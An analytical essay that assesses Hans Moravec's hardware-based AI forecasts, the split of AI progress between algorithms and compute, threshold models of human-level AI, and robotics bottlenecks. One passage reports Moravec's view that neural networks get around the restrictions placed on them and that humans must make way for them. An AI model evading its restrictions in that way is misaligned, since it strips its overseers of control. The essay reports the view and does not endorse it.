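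In his last reply, Hanson argued that to choose between the rows, Moravec needed to say how many trials AI required and how the rate of successful trials depended on the numbers of researchers and computers. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. The criticism is sound because in Moravec's model AI appears as soon as the hardware is fast enough, provided the researchers have finished their work, but nothing in the model determines whether they have.

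Moravec said that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge." Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up collecting that knowledge. Moravec never fully answered, but he conceded that other bottlenecks could appear in extreme cases and hoped that a robot industry would pay for more experiments and data.

Kimi K2's 12 trillion words of training text take up about 70 terabytes at six bytes a word, so Moravec had the right order of magnitude. But Hanson was right that knowledge was a separate requirement. AI developers got most of it from the web, where people had put it for other reasons. Cheap computers helped to create the web, but a forecaster could not have predicted from a curve of MIPS per dollar that the web would fill up with usable training text.

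### Who paid for the computers?

In his paper, Moravec asked why anyone would tie up a rare $20 million supercomputer to develop "one ersatz-human" when millions of real humans were available at low cost. David Villa, another reader whose commentary appeared in the same set as Hanson's, gave two reasons. A successful project would prove that human-level AI was possible, and spending a little more might produce a machine that could improve itself. Moravec replied that such a project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, because someone would also have to keep the computer busy, and that too few people thought it would pay off.

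Moravec's price of $20 million was good, but he was wrong to think that nobody would pay it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A run of 10^26 operations, the limit that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under, costs about $140 million if a company rents chips at $2 an hour and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The second figure is more than three times Moravec's price after inflation.

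Moravec already had the idea that makes expensive training worthwhile. His factory supercomputers were to train each program once for all customers, as AI companies do now. A $140 million training run costs $1.40 per user when divided among 100 million users. Yet he imagined that a supercomputer matching a brain would produce a single artificial person. His estimate of the computing needed to run an AI probably misled him, because an AI that needs a whole supercomputer to think cannot serve many customers, however cheaply its owner can copy the program. Language models turned out to need very little computing to run, even though training them takes a great deal.

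Moravec's "lottery tickets" argument describes the 2010s better than the 2020s. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two other researchers at the University of Toronto revived interest in neural networks with an image classifier trained on two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which they had trained on eight processors for three and a half days. Many small teams could afford such experiments, and most led nowhere. Companies concentrated their spending only after some had succeeded. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors that it had built for OpenAI. Moravec had suggested in his replies to Hanson that "Microsoft or someone else" might one day give its researchers far more computing power, though he expected this to speed up the work only somewhat.

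Moravec's model also assumed a fixed budget of $200 million a year for the whole field, about $400 million in today's money, so more computers meant fewer researchers. Outside the model, he hoped for far more money. He told Villa that if utility robots became a mass market, market forces would generate "investment dwarfing any government program." The investment came, but it went to language models first, and companies paid for both large computers and many experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of the models it released.

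### Moravec's own verdict

In the April 2026 interview, Moravec judged AI broadly on track but explained what he had got wrong. According to 虎嗅网, he had expected engineers to design an advanced AI's mind in modules, writing particular abilities into it and permitting or forbidding particular behaviour. Neural networks instead develop their own internal structure from data, with little human guidance.

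He had defended this view in a published reply to Anders Sandberg, in the same commentaries as Hanson's. He wrote that control and learning methods more specialised than neural nets seemed "much superior for robots." He argued that the brain had to rely on huge numbers of very slow components, while a robot with a fast processor did not.

Hinton worked on neural networks down the corridor from Moravec at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec did not take them seriously. According to 虎嗅网, he thought copying the brain's wiring without understanding it was as hopeless as a cargo cult, whose followers build control towers and aeroplanes from bamboo but get nothing that flies. The article points out that Moravec's critics had used much the same argument against him, since he too proposed to reach intelligence without a theory of it.

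McCarthy wanted the theory first, whereas Moravec expected human-level AI to come mostly from large amounts of computing and accumulated knowledge, and a long process of trial and error. This describes the training of a language model fairly well, which counts in his favour. He was wrong about the kind of program and about the need to start with robots. How much of his mechanism held therefore depends on how specifically it is described, and a fair judge should set the level of detail before looking at the results.

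The mechanism still matters, because Moravec drew other conclusions from it. In a 1995 interview in Elon University's database of old predictions, he said that everything would depend on how people created the machines, and that crafting them and the corporate laws to control them would be humanity's most important task. That optimism made sense if engineers could write a robot's motives into its program. In 2026 he no longer thought so. He had seen neural networks get around their restrictions, and he expected that humans would have to make way for the networks, whatever people did. So his mistake about how engineers would build minds also undermined his forecast about controlling them.

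Moravec was modest about his success and said that sometimes a person is just lucky. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* asks which part of his forecast was genuinely right and which was right by accident.

### How much of the progress came from better algorithms?

If better algorithms caused most of the progress, a forecaster who looked only at hardware got the date right largely by accident. The best available estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then fitted the equation

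C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's ability and F is its training compute. The slope k gives how much ability extra computing buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms.

The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same methods and data, so the differences between them came from computing alone. k averaged 0.168 across the three families. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

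The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year, and better algorithms account for 54 percent of that. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to training compute growing by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Only part of that growth came from falling prices. By Epoch AI's figure, the performance per dollar of AI chips improves by 49 percent a year, which leaves a factor of about three for bigger budgets and longer training runs.

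| Source of progress | Growth per year | Share of the gain in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 6 times | 54% |
| Bigger budgets and longer runs | 3 times | 34% |
| Cheaper computing | 1.5 times | 12% |

Moravec based his dates on the price curve in the last row, which on these figures accounts for only about an eighth of recent progress.

Algorithms' share of the progress is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of 4 a year based on the Llama 2 models and 20 based on Llama 3.1, and they do not know why the two estimates differ so much. Their full range is 1 to 50. In terms of ability, algorithms contribute 0.1 to 0.5 a year, or 18 to 91 percent of the total.

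Over a longer period, cheap hardware looks much more important. A PDP-10 of the 1970s would have needed about 10 billion years to train GPT-3, and even an algorithm a million times more efficient would have taken 10,000 years. McCarthy's view that the computers of his day were fast enough is hard to defend for anything that learns the way a language model does.

The two contributions also probably can't be separated cleanly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, using only part of a network for each token saves 10 percent at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher in 1998 could have tried such an idea, seen almost no benefit and dropped it. Ho and colleagues assume that improvements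 help equally at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay had argued about the same problem in 2021. Shulman made a case for giving hardware the most weight. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected by asking whether any affordable amount of computing would let an Eliza-style chatbot, which follows simple scripts, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range in which extra computing helps, and that new algorithms matter mainly because they extend that range.

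Chess fits Xu's account. In the same discussion, Christiano compared the 1995 computer chess champion with Stockfish 8. Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have made the winning performance far more than a thousand times cheaper. Hardware therefore mattered more for matching the 1995 champion, but software mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, which the old program could hardly have reached on any computer.

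IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a December 2026 statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that computing power tracks the best models' progress less closely than outsiders expected. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Anthropic has an interest in seeming efficient, but it has also proposed that regulators lower their threshold for large developers' models from 10^26 operations to 10^25, and expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

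Changes of method also alter the speed of progress, and hardware curves cannot predict this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that someone extending the trend in September 2024, just as these models appeared, would have underestimated the following year's progress.

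Moravec's premise may yet become more accurate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. When AI systems look for better algorithms, the number of researchers depends on the available computing power, which therefore sets the pace of algorithmic progress too.

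### What is a correct date evidence for?

A correct forecast supports a theory only if the outcome was more likely under that theory than under its rivals. In symbols,

new odds = old odds × P(outcome if A is true) ÷ P(outcome if B is true)

where A and B are the two theories and the odds are for A against B.

We can compare Moravec's view in 1998 with McCarthy's, that AI was waiting for a few great ideas, by how probable each made fluent conversation on almost any subject by 2026. Moravec's forecasts put this at about 2040 in one version and 2048 in another, so someone who shared his view might have given it a 10 percent chance. Someone who shared McCarthy's might have had no idea when the great ideas would come and spread the date evenly over the next century, which gives 28 percent. The outcome then favours McCarthy's view by almost three to one. These probabilities are invented, but any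 reasonable choice must reflect that Moravec expected conversation much later than it came.

The way AI improved is better evidence for Moravec than the date is. Developers found that the same kind of network keeps improving as they train it with more computing power. In 1998, a supporter of Moravec might have given that a 70 percent chance and a supporter of McCarthy 10 percent, so it favours Moravec by seven to one. The date counts against him, but multiplying the two ratios still leaves him ahead by about two and a half to one because his mechanism held in its broadest form.

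The mathematician I. J. Good had the opposite record. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) looks back at Good's 1964 paper, the source of the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one and start an "intelligence explosion". Good wrongly thought such a machine was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century, but he also thought it would probably contain a vast artificial neural network. Moravec's dates would have been more useful to someone planning in 1990, though Good's paper was the better guide to what to build.

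A forecaster can use the same mechanism to make other forecasts. Moravec used his to predict a robot that could do almost any simple chore by 2010. That prediction failed, which is a reason to trust his mechanism less, even where it happened to give a good date. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* asks about the reverse case, whether he would be a failed forecaster or a successful theorist if human-level AI came twenty years after 2040 but machines did succeed humanity as he expected. He would be both, because the missed date would matter to someone setting a deadline but much less to someone trying to understand AI.

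### Lucky dates

Exponential growth makes it common for a forecast's date to be right by luck. Suppose someone in 1997 had known that producing fluent text would take about 3 × 10^23 training operations, as it did for GPT-3, and that a company would pay $5 million for them. A 100-MIPS home computer costing $1,000 performs about 10^16 instructions in three years, so $5 million would have bought 5 × 10^19 operations. The shortfall is a factor of 6,000, or between 12 and 13 doublings. The forecast date would be 2010 if computing power per dollar doubled every year, 2016 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2028 at Epoch AI's slower rate for graphics cards.

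GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so this forecaster would have had the right mechanism but still faced a range of eighteen years. Moravec compared home computers with brains and also arrived at the 2020s. A wrong theory can easily give the same decade as a right one when both dates come from the same growth in computer power.

Even the hardware date held for a reason Moravec doubted. Dan Clemmensen, a computer engineer who commented alongside Hanson, objected that Moravec had assumed the cheap machine would be a general-purpose computer. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a strong example of a useful specialised circuit, but thought "even there the advantage may be fleeting." The advantage lasted, and graphics cards reached his target while ordinary processors are still more than 100 times too slow. Moravec still deserves most of the credit, because he was extending a trend from a century of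 price records, and that trend had already continued through several changes of technology.

Forecasters also improve their chances of being right by giving more than one date. *Robot* forecasts human-level machines by 2040, but in April 1998, in his reply to Villa, Moravec wrote of "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020." If year 1 of his model is 1998, full AI arrives in 2017. An admirer can now quote the 2020 remark, and a critic can quote his forecast for the robots of 2010. The book is fairer to score, because Moravec worked out a schedule for it, while the remark was casual.

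Deadlines cause a similar problem. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* calls remarkably accurate his 1988 forecast that $1,000 would buy 10 trillion operations a second by 2030. Graphics cards at about that price reached the target by 2018, so the forecast was right if 2030 was a deadline, but about twelve years too late if it was an estimate of the date.

### Remembered forecasters and scored records

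People still discuss Moravec in 2026 partly because he looks right, which makes his success weaker evidence. If twenty forecasters each picked a year at random from the same century, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one would hit the correct decade, and later readers would remember that one. Scorers can correct for this by first choosing forecasters by a rule that ignores how they did, then scoring everything they predicted.

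A few people have scored futurists' predictions. In 2010 Kurzweil counted 127 of his own 147 predictions for 2009 (86 percent) as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, and they found roughly as many wrong as right. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers judge 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 statements about 2019, and they marked more than half false. The results depended on who judged, and they were worse for predictions made twenty years ahead than for those made ten years ahead.

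Other long-range forecasters have done about as well as Kurzweil did when independent judges scored him. In 2022 the research group Arb scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and found that 174 of 392 were right, or 44 percent, leaving out near misses. Moravec was clearly right about the hardware date, roughly right about the limit on AI and possibly right about the brain. That is a respectable but not extraordinary score for predictions made 28 years ago, and six parts chosen after the event are a poor sample.

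Forecasts of human-level AI have their own bias toward dates 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions in 2012 and found that over a third fell in that range, regardless of when they were made. Moravec's forecasts of 1988 and 1998 were for about forty years ahead, beyond this most common range.

Sceptics' forecasts need scoring too. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil with a subtitle that puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power". If this refers to the old joke that fusion is always 20 years away, it is consistent with any delay, so it gets no credit for predicting one.

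Very few of the hardware-based forecasts of machine ability made before 2000 have reached their dates. Moravec's forecast from the 1970s expired in the 1980s and was wrong. Vinge's window stays open until 2030, Bostrom's until about 2033 and Moravec's last one until 2040. Kurzweil's Turing-test forecast for 2029 is the clearest case of a date that held without its mechanism. It has already come true as he worded it, four years early and without the cheap hardware he thought it needed.

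## Is there one amount of computing at which AI becomes human-level?

There is almost certainly no single amount. Machines have matched people at different tasks with very different amounts of computing, and some tasks also require data, quick feedback or a better robot body. Language models' scores on different tests rise together, so one scale of general ability is useful for comparing models with each other, but people fit on that scale much less well.

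### Three models

In the formulas below, C is the training compute of the largest AI system in a given year. The formulas would work the same way if C were the compute used to run the system.

A single-threshold model has one critical amount, C*:

AI is human-level at everything when C ≥ C*

People assume that AI becomes human-level at a single amount of computing when they treat the date when computers match the brain's computing power as the date of human-level AI. Moravec's forecasts were less simple, since his robot generations needed from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS.

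A task-threshold model gives every task its own amount:

AI is human-level at task i when C ≥ Cᵢ

This is closer to Moravec's landscape of abilities, in which computer power rises like water over uneven ground. Each ability has its own threshold, and AI becomes human-level at everything only when the amount of computing, C, passes the largest one.

In a conditional-threshold model, each amount also depends on other things:

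AI is human-level at task i when C ≥ Cᵢ(Dᵢ, Fᵢ, Bᵢ)

Dᵢ is the amount of useful training data, Fᵢ is how easily a computer can check an attempt, and Bᵢ is the quality of the robot's body, if the task needs one. Improving any of them lowers Cᵢ, but if one is bad enough, no amount of computing is enough. On feedback (Fᵢ), *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a "verifier's rule", proposed in 2025, which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

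Invented numbers can illustrate how the models differ. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^25 operations in 2024 and grows tenfold every two years. Suppose also that training an AI to write an essay, prove a theorem or clear a table would take 10^25 operations if developers had a billion hours of examples of that task, and that each tenfold drop in examples raises the computing needed tenfold.

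| Task | Hours of examples | Computing needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an essay | 1 billion | 10^25 | 2024 |
| Proving a theorem | 100 million | 10^26 | 2026 |
| Clearing a table | 1 million | 10^28 | 2030 |

A single-threshold model with C* at 10^25 puts all three tasks in 2024. A task-threshold model can reproduce the table exactly by treating the third column as fixed, but it differs from the conditional model when someone collects more data. If a company records 100 million hours of people clearing tables, the conditional model moves that task from 2030 to 2026 without any change in computing, while the task-threshold model leaves it in 2030.

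Computing may not be able to replace missing data at all. The robot would then need the full billion hours of recordings, which would not exist until 2035 if recordings grew tenfold every three years from a million hours in 2026.

The robot experiments of 2026 favour the conditional model, because a robot more than doubled its score with the same hands when researchers added human video to its training. This evidence is not conclusive, since training on more video also takes more computing. Unlike the simpler models, the conditional model lets a forecaster explain any missed date by pointing to a missing ingredient, so it is worth testing only if the forecaster says beforehand how much data a task needs.

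### Evidence for a common scale

The best evidence for a single scale comes from tables of AI models' scores on different tests. Researchers look for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If the tests measured unrelated abilities, no single sum would account for much of that variation.

A single factor accounts for most of the variation in AI models' test scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve tests, counting each reasoning-effort setting of a model as a separate configuration. One component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent across 156 models and ten tests. Both papers took their scores from the same leaderboard, run by Artificial Analysis, so their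 agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a different, more varied collection of tests, and its main component captures less of the variation in scores, about half. This is perhaps partly because the tests include video, games and operating a computer. Even so, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests' rankings of the same models, and it was nearly as high between categories such as mathematics and coding as within them.

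This agreement makes combined indices possible. Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 tests, using the method of Ho and colleagues. The method places models and tests on one scale, so that a model's expected score on a test depends on how far its ability is above or below the test's difficulty. Researchers can then compare two models that were never given the same test.

Studies disagree about whether anything besides the common factor matters. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three factors with another that found only one. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and got the best fit from a general factor plus a separate factor for each test. They also found that as models grow, they can improve on one test while getting worse on another.

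Zhu measured how much the extra factors help predict scores on four tests of paid or practical work from scores on the other tests. The plain average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. This small gain disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

### Why do the scores rise together?

One explanation is that newer models are better at everything. Zhu's main factor follows release date fairly closely. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the margin of error includes no fall. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that the main factor in earlier studies was partly a stand-in for model size.

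Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on all the tests, and developers can raise scores only by improving it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. The test scores would look much the same in both worlds.

Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were unusually good at working through tasks with software and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This matched Anthropic's priorities at the time, so its extra effort in one area had not carried over to the others. However, the component is barely distinguishable from chance, and those models are now old.

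A forecaster of human-level AI should expect robots to improve as a by-product of better language models in the deep world, but only with separate funding in the contingent world.

AI could reach human level at different amounts of computing on different tests, even if a single common factor explains how models' scores differ, because that factor doesn't determine how well people do on each test. Suppose models start with equal scores on a science exam and a puzzle test, and each new generation gains five points on both. The two scores are perfectly correlated. But if the average person gets 25 on the exam and 95 on the puzzles, models will match people on the exam fourteen generations before they match them on the puzzles.

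### What happens when tests leave out physical work?

None of Zhu's twelve tests involves physical work. Zhu also set aside the only test with images, because too few models had taken it. A factor summarises only the tests that go into it, so "general" ability in these studies means ability at tasks done with text and code.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the main component's share of the variation is

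share = (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

Zhu's twelve tests have an average correlation of 0.79, which implies that their main component accounts for 81 percent of the variance, close to the measured figure. Suppose twelve physical tests were added that also correlated at 0.79 with each other but only at 0.2 with the original twelve. The main component's share would fall to 50 percent, and a second component, separating physical from mental work, would account for another 30 percent. If the physical tests instead correlated at 0.6 with the original twelve, the main component would still account for 70 percent.

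Nobody knows the true figure, but it is probably not close to zero for robots that run on general models. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) found that models' scores at controlling robots correlated positively with their scores on four ordinary tests, especially those of visual understanding and reasoning about physical situations. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between the general ability of vision-language models and the performance of robot models built from them on Calvin, a set of simulated tasks. However, one robot test may be a poor guide to another. *Robobench* (2025) found that performance on Calvin depended most on reasoning about what the model perceives, while performance on another test, Libero, depended most on recognising what a robot can do with an object.

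Scores on physical tests might therefore correlate well with the common factor even if robots remained far below people. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), all four leading models scored lower on handling objects than on following instructions, spatial reasoning or coping with changed conditions. *Colosseum V2* (2026) points to the limited robot data used to train such systems, the best-supported explanation so far.

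### Profiles of abilities

Some researchers score AI on separate abilities instead of reporting only one number. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) follows a standard theory from psychology to divide human intelligence into ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

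These scores are more than a year old, so the profile of a leading model has certainly changed. The total depends on giving all ten abilities the same weight. A system that could never remember anything new could still reach 90 percent, although it would be useless in most jobs after the first day. The definition leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to measure minds rather than bodies.

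The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, did include physical abilities when its experts rated the AI of November 2024 on nine scales from 1 to 5. Language, vision, creativity and knowledge got a 3, while problem solving, social interaction, handling objects and robotic intelligence got a 2. This profile is flatter than the others, but the OECD explains that it put past achievements at the bottom of each scale and unsolved problems at the top, which pushed every rating towards 2 or 3. Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a profile of ten mental faculties (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026).

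A profile is more useful for dating human-level AI if it comes from the same analysis of people and models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a LessWrong post, replaces the single scale of Epoch AI's index with four abilities. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't rank people above models on one test and below them on the other. The four-ability analysis also predicts scores left out of the fitting much better than a single index does.

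| Ability | Best models at the end of August 2026 | Projected next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group, including committees of experts | None left |
| Long tasks on a computer | About level with a skilled generalist | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |

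The fourth ability covers older question-answering tests that no leading model has taken recently, so its result means little.

AI's lead in science mostly reflects recall across many fields. On one of the tests, a skilled person without the right training scores 22 percent, below the 25 percent that guessing would give.

The projected dates are uncertain. Only 6 percent of the possible scores exist, so the analysis needs extra assumptions, such as that each new model in a family tends to be better than the last. Four of the analysis's ten runs gave a different result, in which the average person was still ahead of AI on the puzzles. But the order in which the three abilities reach human level is consistent with the visual tests described earlier, and dates that differ by several years are hard to reconcile with a single threshold.

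### Task length in different fields

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

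AI improved at similar rates on software and screen tasks, with screen tasks staying about two years behind. A task-threshold model, in which tasks have different thresholds on the same scale, implies this pattern. Part of the lag came from clicking in the wrong place, which was involved in more than 75 percent of a sample of failures on one screen test.

Self-driving improved more slowly. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for contest mathematics. The Tesla figure comes from drivers' reports, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead. The time needed to close a gap depends on the growth rate as well as the size of the gap. A fiftyfold gap takes 5.6 doublings to close, which is just under two years at four months per doubling and more than nine years at 20 months.

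Time horizons also work less well outside software. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tested models on long computer tasks, 76 percent of the tasks that took people over two hours were hard for models, but so were 44 percent of those that took people less than half an hour. The researchers conclude that seeing and clicking cause difficulties that task length does not capture. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

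The computing needed to run a model also depends on the length of the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the attack until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. For a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K2, processing that many tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^18 operations, or a little over five hours of computing at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. The model could use the same computer as for a short task if given more time, so operations per second, which Moravec estimated, are a poor measure of how difficult a long task is.

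### Forecasts with a spread of tasks

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced the single threshold with a range. The range starts at the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) needed to train AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. According to *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his best guess was that AI able to do all of them would need 10,000 times as much. He interpolated the requirements in between.

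If the tasks are spread evenly over those four factors of ten, each tenfold increase adds another 20 percent of them. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, so effective compute grows 27-fold a year. At that rate, it would cover the whole range in 2.8 years. Davidson also forecast about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, but he used a different model, in which partial automation attracts investment and speeds up research, which then speeds up automation.

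Later models focus on the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has separate milestones for full automation of coding and for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at almost all cognitive tasks. It put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

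The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR published a simpler model with eight in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR's researcher objected that one parameter in the larger model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can by itself move the predicted date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

These models are better than a single threshold because they allow for AI being useful before it can do everything, but they are not much better tested. Davidson's factor of 10,000 is a judgement, much like an estimate of the brain's computing power, and nobody can check it until AI has done most of the tasks. The models also all concern cognitive work, so they have the same gap as the test collections.

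### How the meaning of "human-level" changes the date

The table uses the evenly spread version of Davidson's model to show how much the timing depends on the definition of human-level AI. It counts years from when AI can do 20 percent of cognitive work, with effective compute growing 27-fold a year. It also assumes, purely for illustration, that a third of paid work is physical and that robots can do none of it.

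| Meaning of "human-level" | Share of cognitive work required | Extra effective compute | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of cognitive work | 50% | 32 times | 1.0 |
| Half of all paid work | 75% | 560 times | 1.9 |
| All cognitive work | 100% | 10,000 times | 2.8 |
| All paid work | More than 100% | No amount is enough | None |

If more than half of paid work were physical, even a threshold of "half of all paid work" would have no date. Economic value is also unevenly spread. An OECD comparison of AI's abilities with what occupations require found that AI was closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work. It was furthest from meeting those of jobs that need judgement in context, an understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions.

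Published forecasts differ in the same way. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date is when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. METR's date of about 2032 is for automating 99 percent of AI research and development. Moravec's 2040 date was for robots that outperform people at any work, physical or intellectual. Different people made these forecasts with different methods, so the definitions don't account for all of the gaps between the dates.

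In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about human-level AI in two ways, which isolates the effect of wording. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that machines could take over every occupation completely by 2116. The two conditions are nearly the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart. A forecaster who says only "human-level AI" could mean either condition. Both dates now look late for cognitive work.

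The answer also depends on how reliable the AI must be. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that models' time horizons are several times shorter at an 80 percent success rate than at 50 percent. An employer would usually want a success rate above 80 percent.

### Is computing at least necessary?

A defender of hardware forecasts can concede that computing power is not sufficient for human-level AI and still argue that it is necessary. Nobody could have trained GPT-3 on a 1970s computer, however much text was available. On this view, the trend in computing power gives the earliest possible date for human-level AI, and data, feedback and bodies determine how much later it arrives.

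This is right about training compute but not about the brain estimate, because AI could hold conversations before its hardware matched that estimate. An amount of computing gives a useful earliest date only if it really is a minimum. The minimum training compute for an ability also falls as algorithms improve, so a forecaster has to predict that trend as well as the price of chips.

### Could automated research close the robotics gap?

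The more interesting defence accepts that tasks have different thresholds and argues that one of them matters far more than the rest. Once AI can do AI research as well as people, developers can run huge numbers of copies. Those copies can design better learning methods, write more accurate simulations and work out how to control robot hands. If they do so quickly, every other ability arrives soon after automated research:

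date for all tasks = date for AI research + delay

A single-threshold model would then be nearly right, with the threshold for AI research in place of C*. This is a serious possibility, given how much of Anthropic's research Claude already leads. Better programs alone could also make robots much more capable, since people operating today's robot hands remotely can do more with them than robots can on their own.

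The argument depends on the delay being short, and research labour is only one of the things that determine how long it is. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at leading companies 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20 percent. Engineering is only part of the work. Experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

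Robotics adds physical work to that list. Suppose a ten-year programme to build a reliable household robot consists of 60 percent thinking and programming and 40 percent building parts, waiting for deliveries and running physical tests. If AI does the thinking and programming 100 times as fast, the programme takes

10 × (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.1 years

Making AI even faster can save only another few weeks. These proportions are invented, and AI would probably shorten the physical part too, by planning fewer and better experiments and running many at once. The company could test a thousand hands in parallel. But to learn whether a hand survives a year of washing dishes, it has to wait much of a year or trust a faster test that may wear the hand out differently.

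Simulation could remove some of the waiting, as it already has for walking. For hands, someone would first have to measure the friction, softness and wear of real objects well enough to simulate them. That is also physical work, but much less than training a robot entirely in the real world.

Data collection looks less likely to be a lasting obstacle, because the largest companies could afford to collect the missing data and can start with wearable sensors instead of waiting for more robots.

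AI would take longer to affect most physical work, because the robots would have to be manufactured. Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Annual production would have to double 13 times to reach 100 million, slightly more than the number of vehicles the world makes each year. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in 2038. AI could help design and run the factories, but they would still need motors, gears, batteries and metal, and their suppliers would have to expand too. The first robot to match a person at any household or factory job could therefore appear a decade before there were enough of them to do most of the world's physical work.
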